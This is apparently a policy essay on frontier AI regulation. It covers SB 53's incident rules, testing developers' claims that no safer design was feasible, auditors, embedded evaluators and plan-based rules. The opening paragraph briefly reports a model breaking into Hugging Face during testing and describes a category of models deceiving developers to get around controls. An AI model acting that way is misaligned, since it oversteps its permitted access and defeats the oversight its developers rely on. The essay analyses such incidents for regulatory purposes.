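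The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow, with most categories requiring a death, an injury or catastrophic harm. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face during testing in July 2026 caused none of these, as far as anyone has reported. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue about whether the break-in qualifies. A chemical regulator that learned only of accidents with casualties would similarly miss most of the leaks that are warning signs of a larger one.

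SB 53 does not require developers to study safer designs. A developer that never considers filtering dangerous biology out of its training data hasn't broken the law unless it promised in its own framework to consider this. The Attorney General can enforce the developer's promises but can't require it to make better ones.

However, the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. If a developer publicly claimed that no safer design was feasible when its own engineers had built one, the Attorney General might have a case. The developer could defend itself by showing that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, which would be easy if the engineers had merely disagreed about whether a safer design was feasible.

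Engineers may be the state's best source of information. SB 53 protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the law, to the Attorney General. Chevron's management did not act on warnings from its corrosion specialists. An AI engineer in the same position could take those warnings to the Attorney General.

SB 53 also overrides city and county rules adopted after the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Contra Costa County, which wrote the strictest chemical ordinance, could not write a similar one for an AI laboratory in the county. The override is defensible because a model trained in one county can do harm anywhere, and fifty local rules would be hard to follow. But it prevents the kind of local experiment that produced the county's chemical ordinance.

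Other states have also passed laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 will require annual audits from 2028.

### Testing a claim that no safer design was feasible

Suppose a state required frontier developers to study safer designs, and one replied that none was feasible. The evidence regulators would need to test that claim depends on the reason the developer gives.

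| Developer's claim | Evidence that would test it | Who has the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring costs too much | Computing bills, and what rivals pay for similar monitoring | Developers |
| Filtered training data would ruin the model | Two models that differ only in their data | Anyone at small scale, but only large developers at full scale |
| A more cautious version would finish too few tasks | Both versions, tested on the same tasks | The developer |
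| Nobody knew of a safer design | Internal proposals and records of experiments | The developer |

The second claim is the easiest for an outsider to test. O'Brien and colleagues have already tested it with small models, one of which has 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. Training takes about six calculations per weight for each token, by the usual rule of thumb, so that model needs about 2.3 × 10^22 calculations, less than a four-thousandth of SB 53's threshold. If a rented chip performs 400 trillion calculations a second and costs $2.50 an hour, training the model would cost about $40,000, so a regulator could afford to train several.

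The developer could fairly reply that results from a small model may not hold for a large one. Repeating the experiment at a tenth of SB 53's compute threshold would cost about $17 million per model at the same prices, and no public agency could afford to do this for every disputed claim. The regulator would still not have the developer's data or methods.

An AI regulator may not have to run the tests itself. It could leave the work to the company and judge the result, as Contra Costa County does with refineries. Before the main training run, it could make the developer train two small models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and hand over both. The developer already has the data, staff and computers. The regulator's engineers would need to check that the comparison was fair, which takes far less computing power than running it.

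An AI regulator could also get to know each company, as Contra Costa's engineers can but EPA's inspectors can't, because only a handful train models at this scale. A team of twenty engineers could assign two or three to each developer. But they would have to keep up with frequent releases, and the agency would compete with the companies it oversees for a small pool of specialists.

The regulator also needs the power to see the evidence and reject the claim. The European Commission has had much of this power over general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model, with help from outside experts if necessary. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious risk and can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue. The Commission could therefore dispute a developer's claim that a safer option was infeasible, if it had engineers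 who could say what the developer should have done instead.

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have technical staff who test advanced models, but they rely on agreements with developers and can't order a company to redesign a model. They could show that a safeguard fails. If the company then said that a better one was impracticable, they could at most publish their disagreement, and confidentiality terms in the agreement might prevent even that.

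### Auditors and evaluators inside the company

A government that lacks engineers can let private auditors do the checking, as Illinois plans to. New York City's experience with audits of hiring tools shows that an auditor's independence doesn't guarantee a thorough check. Most employers rent these tools, so they and their auditors usually lack access to the vendor's software and training data. Cen and Alur noted in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the city's rules also let the auditor decide how to examine the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two honest auditors could therefore reach different conclusions about the same software, and a client could choose the one it expected to be more lenient.

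A frontier developer owns its model, so it could give an auditor full access, or only a few weeks with the finished model and no training records. In the second case, the auditor could test what the model does but couldn't determine whether the developer had a safer way to build it. An audit that only checks whether the company followed its own framework would have the same limit. California's 2026 registry of auditors may help people find an auditor, but being listed doesn't give an auditor access to a developer's laboratory.

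Who pays auditors can also affect what they report. Wright and colleagues cite an experiment by Esther Duflo and others with pollution auditors in India. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported false readings just below the legal limit. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their work, the auditors reported more honestly and the factories polluted less. A state could run AI audits the same way, with developers paying into the fund, though random assignment would be harder because so few people are qualified to audit AI.

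Another remedy is to embed outside evaluators in the laboratory. An auditor who arrives after training can only criticize a design that has already cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but an embedded evaluator can ask about filtering the training data while the company is still choosing it. An evaluator who talks to engineers every week may also hear about the safer version that management turned down.

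But when a company hosts embedded evaluators voluntarily, it decides which meetings they attend, which records they see and what they may publish, and it can end the arrangement. It is most likely to restrict them when their findings would cost it money. A law could address this by giving evaluators a right of access and a duty to report to the regulator. Evaluators may also come to share the staff's assumptions. Rotating them between companies would help with this and would let them learn what other developers consider feasible, but developers would worry about their trade secrets.

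### Leashes and paperwork

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer explained when governments should require companies to plan, and Coglianese has since applied the idea to AI. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue that fixed technical rules suit AI badly. The same model may write code, answer medical questions and control other software, and it can change within months. A regulator can't list every harm in advance or prescribe a design for each use, but it can require companies to look for the harms themselves, write down how they will manage them, test their measures and keep revising the plan.

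Coglianese and Crum's argument is strong where companies haven't looked hard enough. They discuss a self-driving car that killed a woman crossing a dark road in Arizona in 2018. Its software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but failed to classify her correctly or predict whether their paths would meet. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have called for more testing at night. Requiring a plan can lead to this kind of improvement, because the change costs little once somebody thinks of it and the company has no reason to refuse.

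They also cite evidence that such rules can work, namely the fall in toxic releases that Bennear measured and a drop in foodborne illness after the government required food companies to plan for hazards. Both harms happen often enough to be counted, unlike the disasters that the frontier laws mainly aim to prevent.

The argument is weaker where a company already knows of a safer option but doesn't want to pay for it, as one of Coglianese and Crum's own examples shows. Developers can train a medical model with information from human experts, such as where radiologists look on an X-ray, so that it learns to rely on the right features. This is expensive and doesn't always work. Coglianese and Crum would have companies consider the method and explain whether and how they should use it, but would not make them use it. New Jersey asks much the same of its chemical plants, with modest results.

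Coglianese and Crum recognize that companies may "go through the motions" and produce plans only for show, so they call for continuing oversight and for audits by regulators or other outsiders, who must be able to see how the company trained and tested its system. For the riskiest systems, they suggest a regulator might have to approve the company's plan and review how it works in practice.

Local Law 144 is not a fair test of the proposal for management-based rules. It makes employers publish a few prescribed statistics but doesn't require a plan for reducing bias, and the city hardly checked even the statistics. A defender of such rules could say that New York left out the human oversight they depend on. But lawmakers can pass a planning requirement without funding anyone to examine the plans, and the companies that must write them have little reason to complain.

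Requiring approval would answer much of the objection about paperwork, because a company that wrote a superficial plan could not proceed until it wrote a better one. It would also bring back some of the difficulties that Coglianese and Crum wanted to avoid. Officials would need to know enough about the technology to say what a rejected plan is missing, and a company waiting for approval may fall weeks behind a rival. Regulators could limit both problems by requiring approval only for the few decisions that are hard to reverse, such as starting a very large training run or publishing a model's weights, and leaving companies to manage the rest under ordinary audits.
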